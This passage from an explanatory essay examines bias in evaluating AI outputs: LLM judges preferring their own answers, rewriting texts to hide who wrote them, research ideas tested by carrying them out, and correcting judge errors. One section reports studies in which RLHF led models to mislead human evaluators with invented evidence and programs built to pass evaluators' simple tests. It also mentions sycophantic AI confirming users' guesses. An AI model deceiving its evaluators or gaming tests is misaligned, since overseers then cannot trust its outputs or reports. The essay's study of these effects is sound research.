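### Replacing two words

Prose has no test suite to show that an edit preserved its meaning. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) addresses part of this problem by using questions with known answers. Five models answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of roughly 4,200 words, each choosing one of four options and giving a short reason. The same models then judged pairs of these answers, given the story or article.

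Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. This let them count harmful self-preference, where a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one. Larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy fell the most when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer over those of other models 73% of the time, while its answer was correct 66% of the time.

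In a separate conversation, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Across the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, self-recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63. This fits the theory that judges recognize their own writing and favor it, but it would also arise if a judge answered both questions by picking the answer it thought was better. Barkhordar and Thapa found signs of this in code, where most judges claimed the longer and better-documented solution as their own. Across 14 pairings of models, a judge's accuracy at recognizing its own code correlated at 0.93 with how often its code was longer.

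Changing the text is a stronger test than a correlation. Mahbub and Feng had Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. It avoided very common words and words from the question. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and rejected their own wrong answers more often. The published figures are most precise for four additional judges:

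| Judge | Rejected its own wrong answer, original text | After replacing two words | Fall in self-recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 1.2 points |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 3.3 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 3.3 points |

The improvement is real but small. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral improved the most although its self-recognition hardly fell, which is some evidence against the theory that weaker recognition caused the improvement. But the comparison is rough because the recognition figures cover all pairs, not just the harmful ones.

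A clumsy synonym could also have made the answer worse, and a judge would then be right to like it less. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their edited versions and found no detectable difference in quality across 2,500 judgments. The researchers also showed edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, and these judges changed their preferences much less than judges evaluating their own work. If an edited answer loses 8 points with its author and 3 points with other judges, for example, only about 5 points can be due to disguising the author.

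The edit can also make a judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is right. When Mahbub and Feng included these cases, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell for the other three. Accuracy fell most for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with the clearest harmful self-preference.

Mahbub and Feng edited only the judge's own answer, so an organizer using their method would have to know which answer that was and treat it differently from the rest. They did not test editing both answers.

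A similar test on code gave mixed results. The judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, each compared their own faulty program with a correct one written by one of six other models. A third model restyled the programs, for example by turning step-by-step instructions into more compact expressions, but kept the comments. Mahbub and Feng discarded the 2% of restyled programs whose output no longer matched the original's.

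Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct program more often against five of the six models. Against GPT-4o, its accuracy rose from 39% to 50%. Llama 3.1 70B improved against three models and stayed the same against the other three. Some of these changes may come from very few cases, since a rise from 66.7% to 83.3% could be one more correct choice out of six. Self-recognition didn't always fall. Llama 3.1 70B became better at recognizing its own code against Mistral 7B, though its accuracy didn't change.

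### When the judge paraphrased its competitor

Replacing two words helps a little, but Mahbub and Feng got the opposite result when they tried to remove all differences in style. They had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers would sound like the judge. Judges then identified their own answers more often than with the original texts, and they also chose their own wrong answers more often.

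Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that, without style cues, the judge relies on whether it agrees with an answer. Suppose a judge has answered B and its competitor has correctly answered C. The judge can favor its own answer because of the wording or because it rates B as correct. Paraphrasing removes the difference in wording, but the judge still rates B as correct, and B is also the obvious choice when it is asked which answer it wrote. Self-recognition can therefore rise even though the text contains fewer traces of its author.

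This explains well why a preference would survive the paraphrase. It is less clear why the preference grew, since the judge's own answer had lost the advantage of a familiar style. The competitor's original wording may have made its argument easier to accept, or the judge may have done a poor job of paraphrasing an argument it disagreed with. The hired raters checked the synonym replacements, not the paraphrases, so their judgments don't rule out poor paraphrasing.

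To test whether style or agreement influenced a judge model more, Mahbub and Feng swapped the reasons given for the two answers. The judge saw its original choice, B, defended in the competitor's words, and the competitor's choice, C, defended in the judge's own words. The three larger models moved toward C, which they had originally rejected, while the two smaller models moved toward B.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models favor their own writing even when it argues against their original choice. But a strong model may have written a better argument for C than its competitor wrote for B, in which case any judge might have preferred C. Showing the crossed answers to outside judges, as in the synonym test, would help show whether the models favored their own style or the better argument.

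Roytburg and colleagues repeated the reading test with three of the five judges and added their control for uncertainty, which subtracts how often a judge accepts another model's wrong answer. Self-preference fell from 30.0% to −6.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 33.5% to −7.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.3% to 6.5% for Llama 4 Scout. Only Scout still favored its own wrong answers over those of other models. The other two accepted wrong answers in general, a problem that hiding the author would not correct. The control did not cover DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick, the two other large models in the original experiment.

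Rewriting has the same limit in mathematics grading, where self-preference is not an issue. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports on 72 student solutions that a language-model judge had misgraded by at least two points. After the solutions were rewritten in a standard format with their logic preserved, the judge was still off by at least two points on 64 of them and gave exactly the right grade on two. Untidy presentation was therefore not the main obstacle to following the students' reasoning.

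### Rewriting the research ideas

Si and colleagues were concerned that, even with a shared template, people might write in a more engaging and informal tone than a language model. They therefore had a language model fully rewrite all the proposals in one academic style before human evaluators read them. Its instructions allowed it to change wording and formatting but not to add, remove or alter any details.

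Experts who tried to distinguish the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. That is encouraging, but as with the orthodontists' guesses, the test was too small to rule out a moderate ability to tell them apart.

In the main experiment, 79 researchers reviewed the rewritten proposals without knowing their source. On a ten-point scale, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. After the rewrite, differences in tone are unlikely to explain the gap, but differences in length and detail still could. The novelty scores also don't measure how well a proposal works when someone carries it out.

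Si and colleagues also worried that the rewriting model might change the content, so Si compared every human proposal with its rewritten version to make sure that nothing was missing. This is far more careful than trusting the model to follow its instructions, but Si knew which proposals were human and, as the paper discloses, had expected the AI ideas to do better. The check would also be less likely to catch a vague plan that had become clearer, because it was designed to catch lost content.

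The instructions required some changes of substance. The rewriting model had to replace any older version of Claude or Llama in a proposal with the latest one, and to delete citations that consisted only of a number. Updating the models kept reviewers from marking down a proposal for naming an outdated one. But the choice of model is part of an experiment plan, so the update may also have fixed a weakness before reviewers saw it.

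### What a rewrite can change

The manager's two briefings show how easily this happens. Suppose her colleague wrote:

> I think leaving early costs about $24,000, which is six months at $4,000. The supplier disputes whether we get the setup fee back, so the total could be higher. I checked the figure in last year's memo and it leaves out two months, so I wouldn't use it.

A language model asked for a neutral business style might produce:

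> Early termination will cost $24,000 (six months at $4,000 per month). The refundability of the setup fee should be confirmed with the supplier.

The rewrite keeps the number and makes the style more uniform, but it drops "I think" and "it could be more", so an estimate now reads as a fact. It also turns a dispute with the supplier into a routine question, and leaves out the warning about the memo and the evidence that the colleague had checked it. An evaluator would see less careful work than the colleague wrote.

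Rewriting could also hide errors in the AI briefing. If the briefing had given three months at $4,000 as $14,000, the rewriting model might correct the total to $12,000. The evaluator would never see the arithmetic error, although the more serious mistake of counting three months instead of six would remain. A rewrite can just as easily introduce an error, for example by turning "six months' notice" into "six months' fees".

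Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that such changes in meaning are common when models revise human writing. They gave models essays that people had written in 2021, along with human feedback on each one, and the models' revisions greatly changed the content. In a separate experiment with human writers, heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. An instruction to change only the style gives the model less freedom than either task did, so a strict rewrite should do less damage, but it is still worth checking whether the rewrite has changed the content or dropped the writer's position.

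To find errors that the rewrite corrected or introduced, a checker can list the factual claims in the original and mark each one as kept, changed or missing in the rewrite. The checker shouldn't know who wrote the original, and should check the human and AI outputs equally. Organizers can also plant a few errors in test passages. If the errors are gone after rewriting, the rewriting model has corrected the work as well as restyled it.

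Hedges need a separate check, because a list of claims can miss a change in certainty. In the example above, it would record "$24,000" as kept. One reader can note how certain each claim is in the original, and another can do the same for the rewrite without seeing those notes. If a claim has changed from "probable" to "certain", the hedge should be restored.

Rewriting outputs into a common style usually means giving them the rewriting model's own style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compares personal stories before and after rewriting by models from three companies. The rewrites used longer words and fewer first-person pronouns, and read more like documents than like someone talking. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. Informal stories from Reddit changed more than stories that were already close to the models' usual style. When human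 and AI work are compared, rewriting will therefore often change the human texts more, giving them more chances to lose something.

A rewrite may also leave traces of the original author. According to *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), having another model paraphrase or translate a text had little effect on how well software could identify the model that originally wrote it. Summarizing made identification harder, but a summary leaves things out. Organizers therefore still need to check whether rewritten texts reveal who or what wrote them.

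The choice of rewriting model matters for similar reasons. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tests whether rewriting hides a writer's native language. No model in the experiment classifies text it rewrote itself, and the rewriting has three strengths, from light proofreading to full revision for fluency. An evaluation of AI outputs could also vary the strength of rewriting, and could use a rewriting model from outside the families of the judge and the models being compared. If a second rewriting model produced a different winner, the result would depend partly on the rewriting.

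### When style is part of the task

Rewriting some outputs in a uniform style removes the quality that evaluators are supposed to judge. If Haverals and Martin had put their literary exercises into one neutral style, readers would have had nothing left to compare, because the assignment was to write in a particular style. The same is true of a speech for a particular speaker, a reply meant to comfort a patient or an explanation for a child. Code comments are harder to classify because they don't affect whether a program passes its tests, but a programmer maintaining it may need them.

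A useful test is whether the person who asked for the work would accept the rewritten version instead of the original. A client who asked for slides would not accept plain paragraphs. A manager who asked only whether to renew a contract probably wouldn't mind losing a few headings, but would mind losing the warning that the exit cost is uncertain.

Many requests involve both, so one version can't serve every purpose. The manager could have one person check the facts in the original briefings, a second compare the content of the rewritten ones, and a third judge whether the originals are clear and pleasant to read. She would then have to decide how to weigh clarity against content, but she could see how each briefing did on both.

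## Errors of substance that remain under blinding

The manager can still believe the AI version's wrong exit cost when both briefings arrive without names and in the same style. The AI briefing would then be a false positive, a wrong output that an evaluator accepts as right. To measure how often blinded evaluators make this mistake, researchers need a more reliable verdict on the same work, such as the result of carrying out a plan or running a program against a full set of tests.

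### Research ideas before and after execution

In the 2024 comparison of research proposals, reviewers didn't know which came from AI, and a language model had rewritten them all in one style. But the reviewers could only predict whether an idea would work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to test some of the ideas by carrying them out.

Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random, anonymous idea on one of them. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code with a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the projects, again without knowing the source of the ideas. The table shows the average scores on a ten-point scale, with each idea counted once.

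| Criterion | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | How much further the AI ideas fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 1.35 |

If the second panel was stricter than the first, that would have lowered both groups' scores, and the last column cancels out any such shared change. All four figures in that column are statistically significant. In effectiveness, the AI ideas went from leading by 1.17 points to trailing by 0.66.

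That final deficit is weak evidence that the human ideas were better. When each idea counts once, none of the differences after execution is significant (*p* = 0.27 for effectiveness). When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every main criterion except novelty. But the four or five reviews of one project all depend on how that project turned out, so they carry less information than reviews of different projects. The study gives stronger evidence that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones.

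The first reviewers were also poor at predicting which ideas would do well. On most criteria, an idea's scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be less exciting once someone carried them out.

Reviewers' comments help explain these mistakes. Before execution, many reviewers assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After execution, nearly all considered the measured results. For example, one AI idea for more empathetic chatbots was little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

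The second panel also noticed missing comparisons with established methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements, and questioned whether a method would work elsewhere. A careful reader could have found some of these problems in the proposal, such as a missing comparison, but could not have told from it whether the method worked.

Changes during execution explain only a small part of the gap. Six AI ideas had called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. No human idea needed this change. In one case, the first reviewers had praised the planned study with native speakers, and a later reviewer criticized its absence. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas. Researchers also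 spent less time executing AI ideas than human ones (94 hours compared with 113), although reviewers rated code quality and faithfulness to the original idea about the same.

The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, and the AI ones came from a model that is now old. A newer system might propose ideas that hold up better when tested, but reviewers would still have to guess the results of experiments that nobody had run.

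### Training a model on human approval

A model's training can make its errors harder to notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve wrong answers that sound convincing, the training rewards those too.

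Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave an early demonstration with two small models. One chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced them.

For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the story model with a reward model built for this task and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes.

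| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators of the trained story model did worse than chance. Evaluators seemed to try at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

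Evaluators' own tests could mislead them because training rewarded the model for passing similar tests. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote and the original model's did not, even though the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set and the original's passed 58.3%.

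The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. On the story questions, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

### A dispute about the training

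In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and argue that the story model had little chance to learn the right answers. The training code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible.

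Chandna and colleagues repeated the training based on Arena votes, but gave the full stories to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

The paper attributes all of the misleading behavior in the original simulation to the missing text, but its results don't fully support this. With the stories shortened again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step therefore seems to have helped too.

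*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said many developers shorten inputs during training, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulated people not having time to check a long text.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. It has less bearing on how people respond to misleading answers, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Blinded readers accepted more of the model's wrong answers, whatever led it to write more convincing ones. The programming result may also be more reliable, because although about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

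### Rankings that agree with accuracy

Evaluators who misjudge many individual answers may still rank models correctly. Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Correct Looks Better* on five benchmarks with known answers, including school mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words, then ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark.

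The judge, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, compared two answers to each question without an answer key and chose the one it was more confident in. Remeli and Hardt used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a ranking of the models. On four of the five benchmarks, this ranking correlated above 0.9 with the ranking by true accuracy, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

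The exception was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, only 4.9% of which the judge itself could answer. About 20% of pairs there were in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge marked each answer as right or wrong.

Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings little. This is surprising because in about 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some basis other than correctness. Even when Remeli and Hardt used only those comparisons, about 16% of model pairs were ranked in the wrong order, compared with 10% for the full data.

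Part of the explanation is that less accurate models often failed to stop after answering, and repeated themselves or continued with new questions. Remeli and Hardt found that when two answers were both right or both wrong, adding this kind of repetition to one of them lowered the chance that the model o3 would choose it from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect.

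The judge was reacting to presentation, but in these data poor presentation tended to come from less accurate models. On one benchmark, the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B repeated itself in 98% of its answers and GPT-4o in none. This link may not help the judge when all the models write well. The comparison also included models with very different abilities. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which is about evaluating search systems, warns that such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve, even if the judge can't separate the best few systems.

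### How wrong verdicts can produce the right order

Suppose the manager's company tests two AI systems on 100 questions about contracts. System A answers 70 correctly and system B answers 60. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever system wrote them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 12 of 40 |
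| Total accepted | 72 | 66 |

The judge wrongly rejects 13 correct answers and wrongly accepts 21 wrong ones, so 34 of its 200 verdicts are mistaken. It still puts A first. More generally, let θ be the share of a system's answers that are correct, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of answers that the judge accepts is

$$s\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (s-f)\,\theta$$

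If *s* and *f* are the same for every system and *s* is larger than *f*, a system with more correct answers will also have more accepted answers, given enough questions to average out chance. The judge can therefore make many mistakes without changing the systems' ranking.

In an extreme example from Remeli and Hardt, Google's Gemma 3 27B marked 91.3% of attempted SimpleQA answers as correct, although even the best model was right only about 54% of the time. Gemma's verdict on a single answer was therefore almost uninformative. But it rejected 8% to 22% of answers from the three least accurate models and only 1% to 2% from the three most accurate, and these few rejections were enough to put about five in six pairs of models in the right order.

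### When errors favor one model

The judge can rank systems in the wrong order if its mistakes help one more than another. Suppose B's wrong answers are more convincing than A's, and the judge accepts 48% of B's and 30% of A's. B then has 54 + 19 = 73 accepted answers and moves ahead of A, which has 72, even though B answered ten fewer questions correctly. These false-positive rates are close to those Wen and colleagues measured for programs before and after training.

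When two systems are closer in accuracy, a smaller difference in how often the judge accepts their wrong answers can reverse their ranking. In this example, B overtakes A once the judge accepts more than 45% of B's wrong answers. If B had answered 69 questions correctly, 32% would be enough.

The same problem can arise in pairwise comparisons when correctness can't decide the choice. Suppose only A is right on 25 questions, only B is right on 15, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 60. If a judge picks the right answer 70% of the time when only one is right, it chooses A in 22 of those 40 pairs. If it splits the other 60 evenly, A wins by 52 to 48. But if it favors B's confident tone and chooses B in 33 of those 60, B wins by 51 to 49.

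Remeli and Hardt also found a case where uneven errors made a ranking less accurate than chance. When Microsoft's phi-4 graded SimpleQA responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted, it marked 77% of the responses that didn't attempt an answer as incorrect. This penalized models that often declined to answer, such as the Claude models, and put about 74% of pairs of models in the wrong order.

Uneven errors may be a particular risk when developers train models to win comparisons. Remeli and Hardt did not test that case, and they limit their conclusions to questions with known answers. Results from other kinds of requests are less encouraging. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, model judges' rankings typically correlated with those of human panels at 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often reordered the models.

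In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, written by nine systems. The judges saw each pair in both orders, with model names hidden. The table compares each judge's ranking with the one based on visitors' votes.

| Judge | Pairs of systems in a different order from the voters' ranking |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 36 |
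| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 of 36 |

The judges differed systematically from the voters. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh. GPT-6 Luna also favored Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did. On 8 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, Opus 5.5 did not reliably agree with the voters at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

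These differences aren't necessarily mistakes, because the voters may have preferred the less accurate answer. Han and Kim suggest that the larger Claude models may give correctness more weight than casual voters do. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have made it a worse judge. But the judges disagreed on the order even with the names hidden, so they can't all be right.

### Running the work

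The most direct way to find an error is to use the work for its intended purpose. In the execution study, carrying out the ideas removed the AI ideas' lead. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for this work, or about $2,700 for an average project before computing costs, compared with $50 for each review. An organizer with a limited budget could have all the proposals reviewed and then have a random sample carried out, which would at least show how far to trust the reviews.

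Running the work is less useful if the tests are too easy or predictable. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study ran the code, but their three to five tests missed errors that a full set could find. The full set had 34 tests on average, written by people without a time limit. Some tests should therefore cover unusual cases, and the organizer should keep those tests out of the model's training.

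Language-model judges can also run checks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that carry out explicit checks from those that read only an output and the material supplied with it. A judge that sees only the AI briefing can confirm that three months at $4,000 comes to $12,000, but only a judge that opens the contract can discover that it requires six months' fees.

### Checking the source instead of the AI's account

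The evaluators in the story experiment could consult the source, but they had only three minutes. A story of 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, which sometimes contained selective or invented quotations.

Chandna and colleagues reached much higher accuracy with full stories, which suggests that access to the source can matter a lot. But they restored the text for both the reward model and the model it was training, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better evaluation.

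Asking the AI to confirm its own account can make the problem worse. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers over several rounds. People became 9.5 points more confident when the feedback confirmed their guesses and 20.6 points less confident when it contradicted them. Fewer people found the rule when the feedback was confirming. An ordinary GPT model raised confidence by 5.4 points, which was statistically similar to the effect of deliberately confirming feedback. If the manager asks the AI system whether three months sounds right, its agreement may reassure her without giving her new evidence.

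### Answer keys, expertise and time

A reference answer makes judging easier because the evaluator can compare the model's answer with it instead of having to know the truth. On SimpleQA, Remeli and Hardt used gpt-oss-120b with an answer key to establish each model's accuracy. Without the key, the same judge put about 17% of model pairs in a different order. But a judge can still make mistakes with a key, as GPT-4 did in the rare-disease comparison.

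Without an answer key, the judge's own knowledge matters more. The table shows how three judges ranked models on SimpleQA by marking each answer right or wrong.

| Judge | SimpleQA questions it could answer | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 17% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 2% |

Stronger judges may also be more consistent on hard questions. Norman and colleagues moved 16 judges to a harder benchmark and measured how often their verdicts changed when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Three judges became at least 2.4 times as inconsistent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent. A consistent judge can still be wrong. Human expertise has limits too, since the reviewers who overrated the AI research ideas were researchers in the field.

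More time probably helps when the evidence is available but slow to check. The answer key for the story questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, while readers with three minutes had error rates above 40%. But the untimed readers didn't face a model arguing for a particular answer, so the difference can't all be due to time. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit.

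Requiring a second judge to agree can catch some errors, but it leaves more comparisons undecided. In Han and Kim's study, GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of 23 pairs of systems and agreed with the voters on only seven. When Haiku or Flash-Lite had to reach the same conclusion, eight conclusions remained and seven of them matched the voters', but the other 15 pairs were undecided. On their own, Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs, and checking one against the other didn't help because they made the same mistake.

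### Correcting the errors that remain

If checking everything is too expensive, an organizer can check a random sample and use it to correct the judge's scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) develops a method of this kind. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{judge's average on all outputs} + \text{average of (human − judge) on the checked sample}$$

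In the contract example with convincing wrong answers, the judge accepted 72% of A's answers and 73% of B's. A large enough sample would show that the correct scores are 70% and 60%, so the judge overstated A's accuracy by 2 points and B's by 13. The organizer has to calculate a separate correction for each system, because subtracting the average error of 7.5 points from both would leave B in the lead.

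The same applies to corrections based on sensitivity and specificity, such as the one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the organizer measured the judge's error rates on A's answers and used them to correct B's score, B's accuracy would appear to be 72% instead of 60%.

A correction can also save only a limited amount of human work. Han and Kim cite a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that it saves at most half of the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates. This may often be the case with the newest models, since a more accurate judge may not exist.

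Developers can also try to reduce misleading answers through training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model during training how strict its evaluator is, then asks it to behave as it would under a strict one. In one experiment, the average rate at which the model agreed with false statements fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Results varied widely, and three of nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

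An average improvement or a corrected score is of limited use for a single decision. A system that is right 95% of the time may still have misread a particular contract, so a manager who needs the notice period has to look it up herself or ask someone who has.

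## When to hide the source and when to reveal it

The main argument against blinding is that a source's record is evidence about its next output, and an evaluator who doesn't know the source can't use that evidence. For example, a manager who can't check every figure in a briefing is helped by knowing how often its author has been wrong before.

### What a source's record adds

Suppose source A makes a serious error in 5% of its briefings and source B in 30%. The manager's office checks every briefing, and the check passes 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With 2,000 briefings from each source, the results would be:

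| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Right briefings that pass | 1,805 of 1,900 | 1,330 of 1,400 |
| Wrong briefings that pass | 40 of 100 | 240 of 600 |
| Share of passed briefings that are wrong | 2.2% | 15.3% |
| Share of failed briefings that are right | 61% | 16% |

A briefing from B that passes the check is seven times as likely to be wrong as one from A that passes. If the manager doesn't know the source, she can only use the combined error rate, which is 280 of 3,415, or 8.2%, so she would trust A's briefings too little and B's too much.

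This can change what she does. Suppose relying on a wrong briefing costs $10,000, and a full review that catches every error costs $500. The expected loss from a briefing that passed is about $220 if it came from A and $1,530 if it came from B, so a review is worth paying for only if it came from B. Without the names, the expected loss is $820 for each one, and she would pay to review them all. The record also helps with briefings that fail, because one from A is still more likely to be right than wrong and is worth a second look.

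A stricter check would reduce the need for the record. To make B's approved briefings as safe as A's are now, the check would have to let through no more than about 5% of B's wrong briefings, down from 40%.

The calculation depends on error rates from similar work by the same version of each system. A system's reputation may not rest on such evidence, and authorship labels changed ratings even when the texts were identical. The 2.2% figure also depends on the manager checking A's work as strictly as B's. If she trusts A and skips the check, 5% of the briefings she relies on will be wrong.

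Forensic scientists have also argued over whether examiners should know the background of a case. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the claim that context makes examiners' decisions more accurate, and Bill Thompson's reply. His model of the decision process shows that irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to accept a match on weaker evidence.

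### Counting reputation twice

The case for revealing the source is much weaker when people use the ratings to measure how good the sources are. Suppose a reader expects A's work to deserve an 8 and B's a 6, but their latest briefings both deserve a 7. An evaluator who shares these expectations and knows who wrote each briefing gives reputation half the weight, so she rates A's 7.5 and B's 6.5. The reader then averages her ratings with his own expectations and gets 7.75 for A and 6.25 for B.

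With blind ratings of 7 for both, he would have arrived at 7.5 and 6.5, with his expectations counted only once. The unblinded ratings widened the gap from 1 point to 1.5 because he treated the evaluator's prior belief as new evidence for his own.

In an extreme case, ratings can stop measuring a source at all. Suppose the manager accepts any briefing that is more likely to be right than wrong. Given the records in the table, she should accept all of A's briefings, even those that fail the check, and only the ones from B that pass. Each decision is reasonable, but her acceptance rates would be 100% for A and 78.5% for B. If A's error rate rose to 30%, she would still accept everything from A until she learned of the change in some other way. With a blind check, the share of A's briefings that pass would fall from 92% to 78.5%, so she would notice the problem.

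### A leaderboard, two suppliers and a single briefing

Whether to hide the source depends on the purpose of the judgment. A leaderboard is meant to measure models, so voters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Readers can consider a developer's reputation afterward. The ranking also becomes part of each model's record, which people can use to decide whether to rely on its work.

A company choosing between two suppliers needs both a blind comparison and the suppliers' past records. Suppose supplier A made serious errors in 10 of 200 briefings last year and supplier B in 60 of 200. In a blind trial this year, evaluators find errors in 5 of 50 briefings from each. If neither supplier has changed its system, the company can combine the results, which gives error rates of 6% for A and 26% for B.

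If B has replaced its model since last year, the old record is weak evidence about the new model, and the company should rely mainly on the trial. But the trial is small, so each supplier's true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The trial results don't already include last year's record, so the company can decide how much weight to give it. If the evaluators had known the suppliers' names, nobody could tell how much of the result came from this year's work.

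A manager checking whether an AI did what she asked must decide whether to use one particular output. If the contract requires six months' fees, a briefing that counts three is wrong whoever wrote it, and the author's record adds nothing once she has checked. The record matters for the claims she has no time to check. It can also help her decide what to check first, such as the citations if the system often invents them. She can compare the briefing with her request before she learns the source, but she should know the source before she relies on the briefing.

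### Judging first and revealing the source later

An organizer can get both a blind judgment and an informed one by controlling when the evaluator learns the source. For the two briefings, an assistant who doesn't rate them could run the process as follows:

1. The assistant removes names, metadata and any statement in the text about who wrote it, then gives each briefing a random code.
2. A coin toss decides which briefing the manager reads first.
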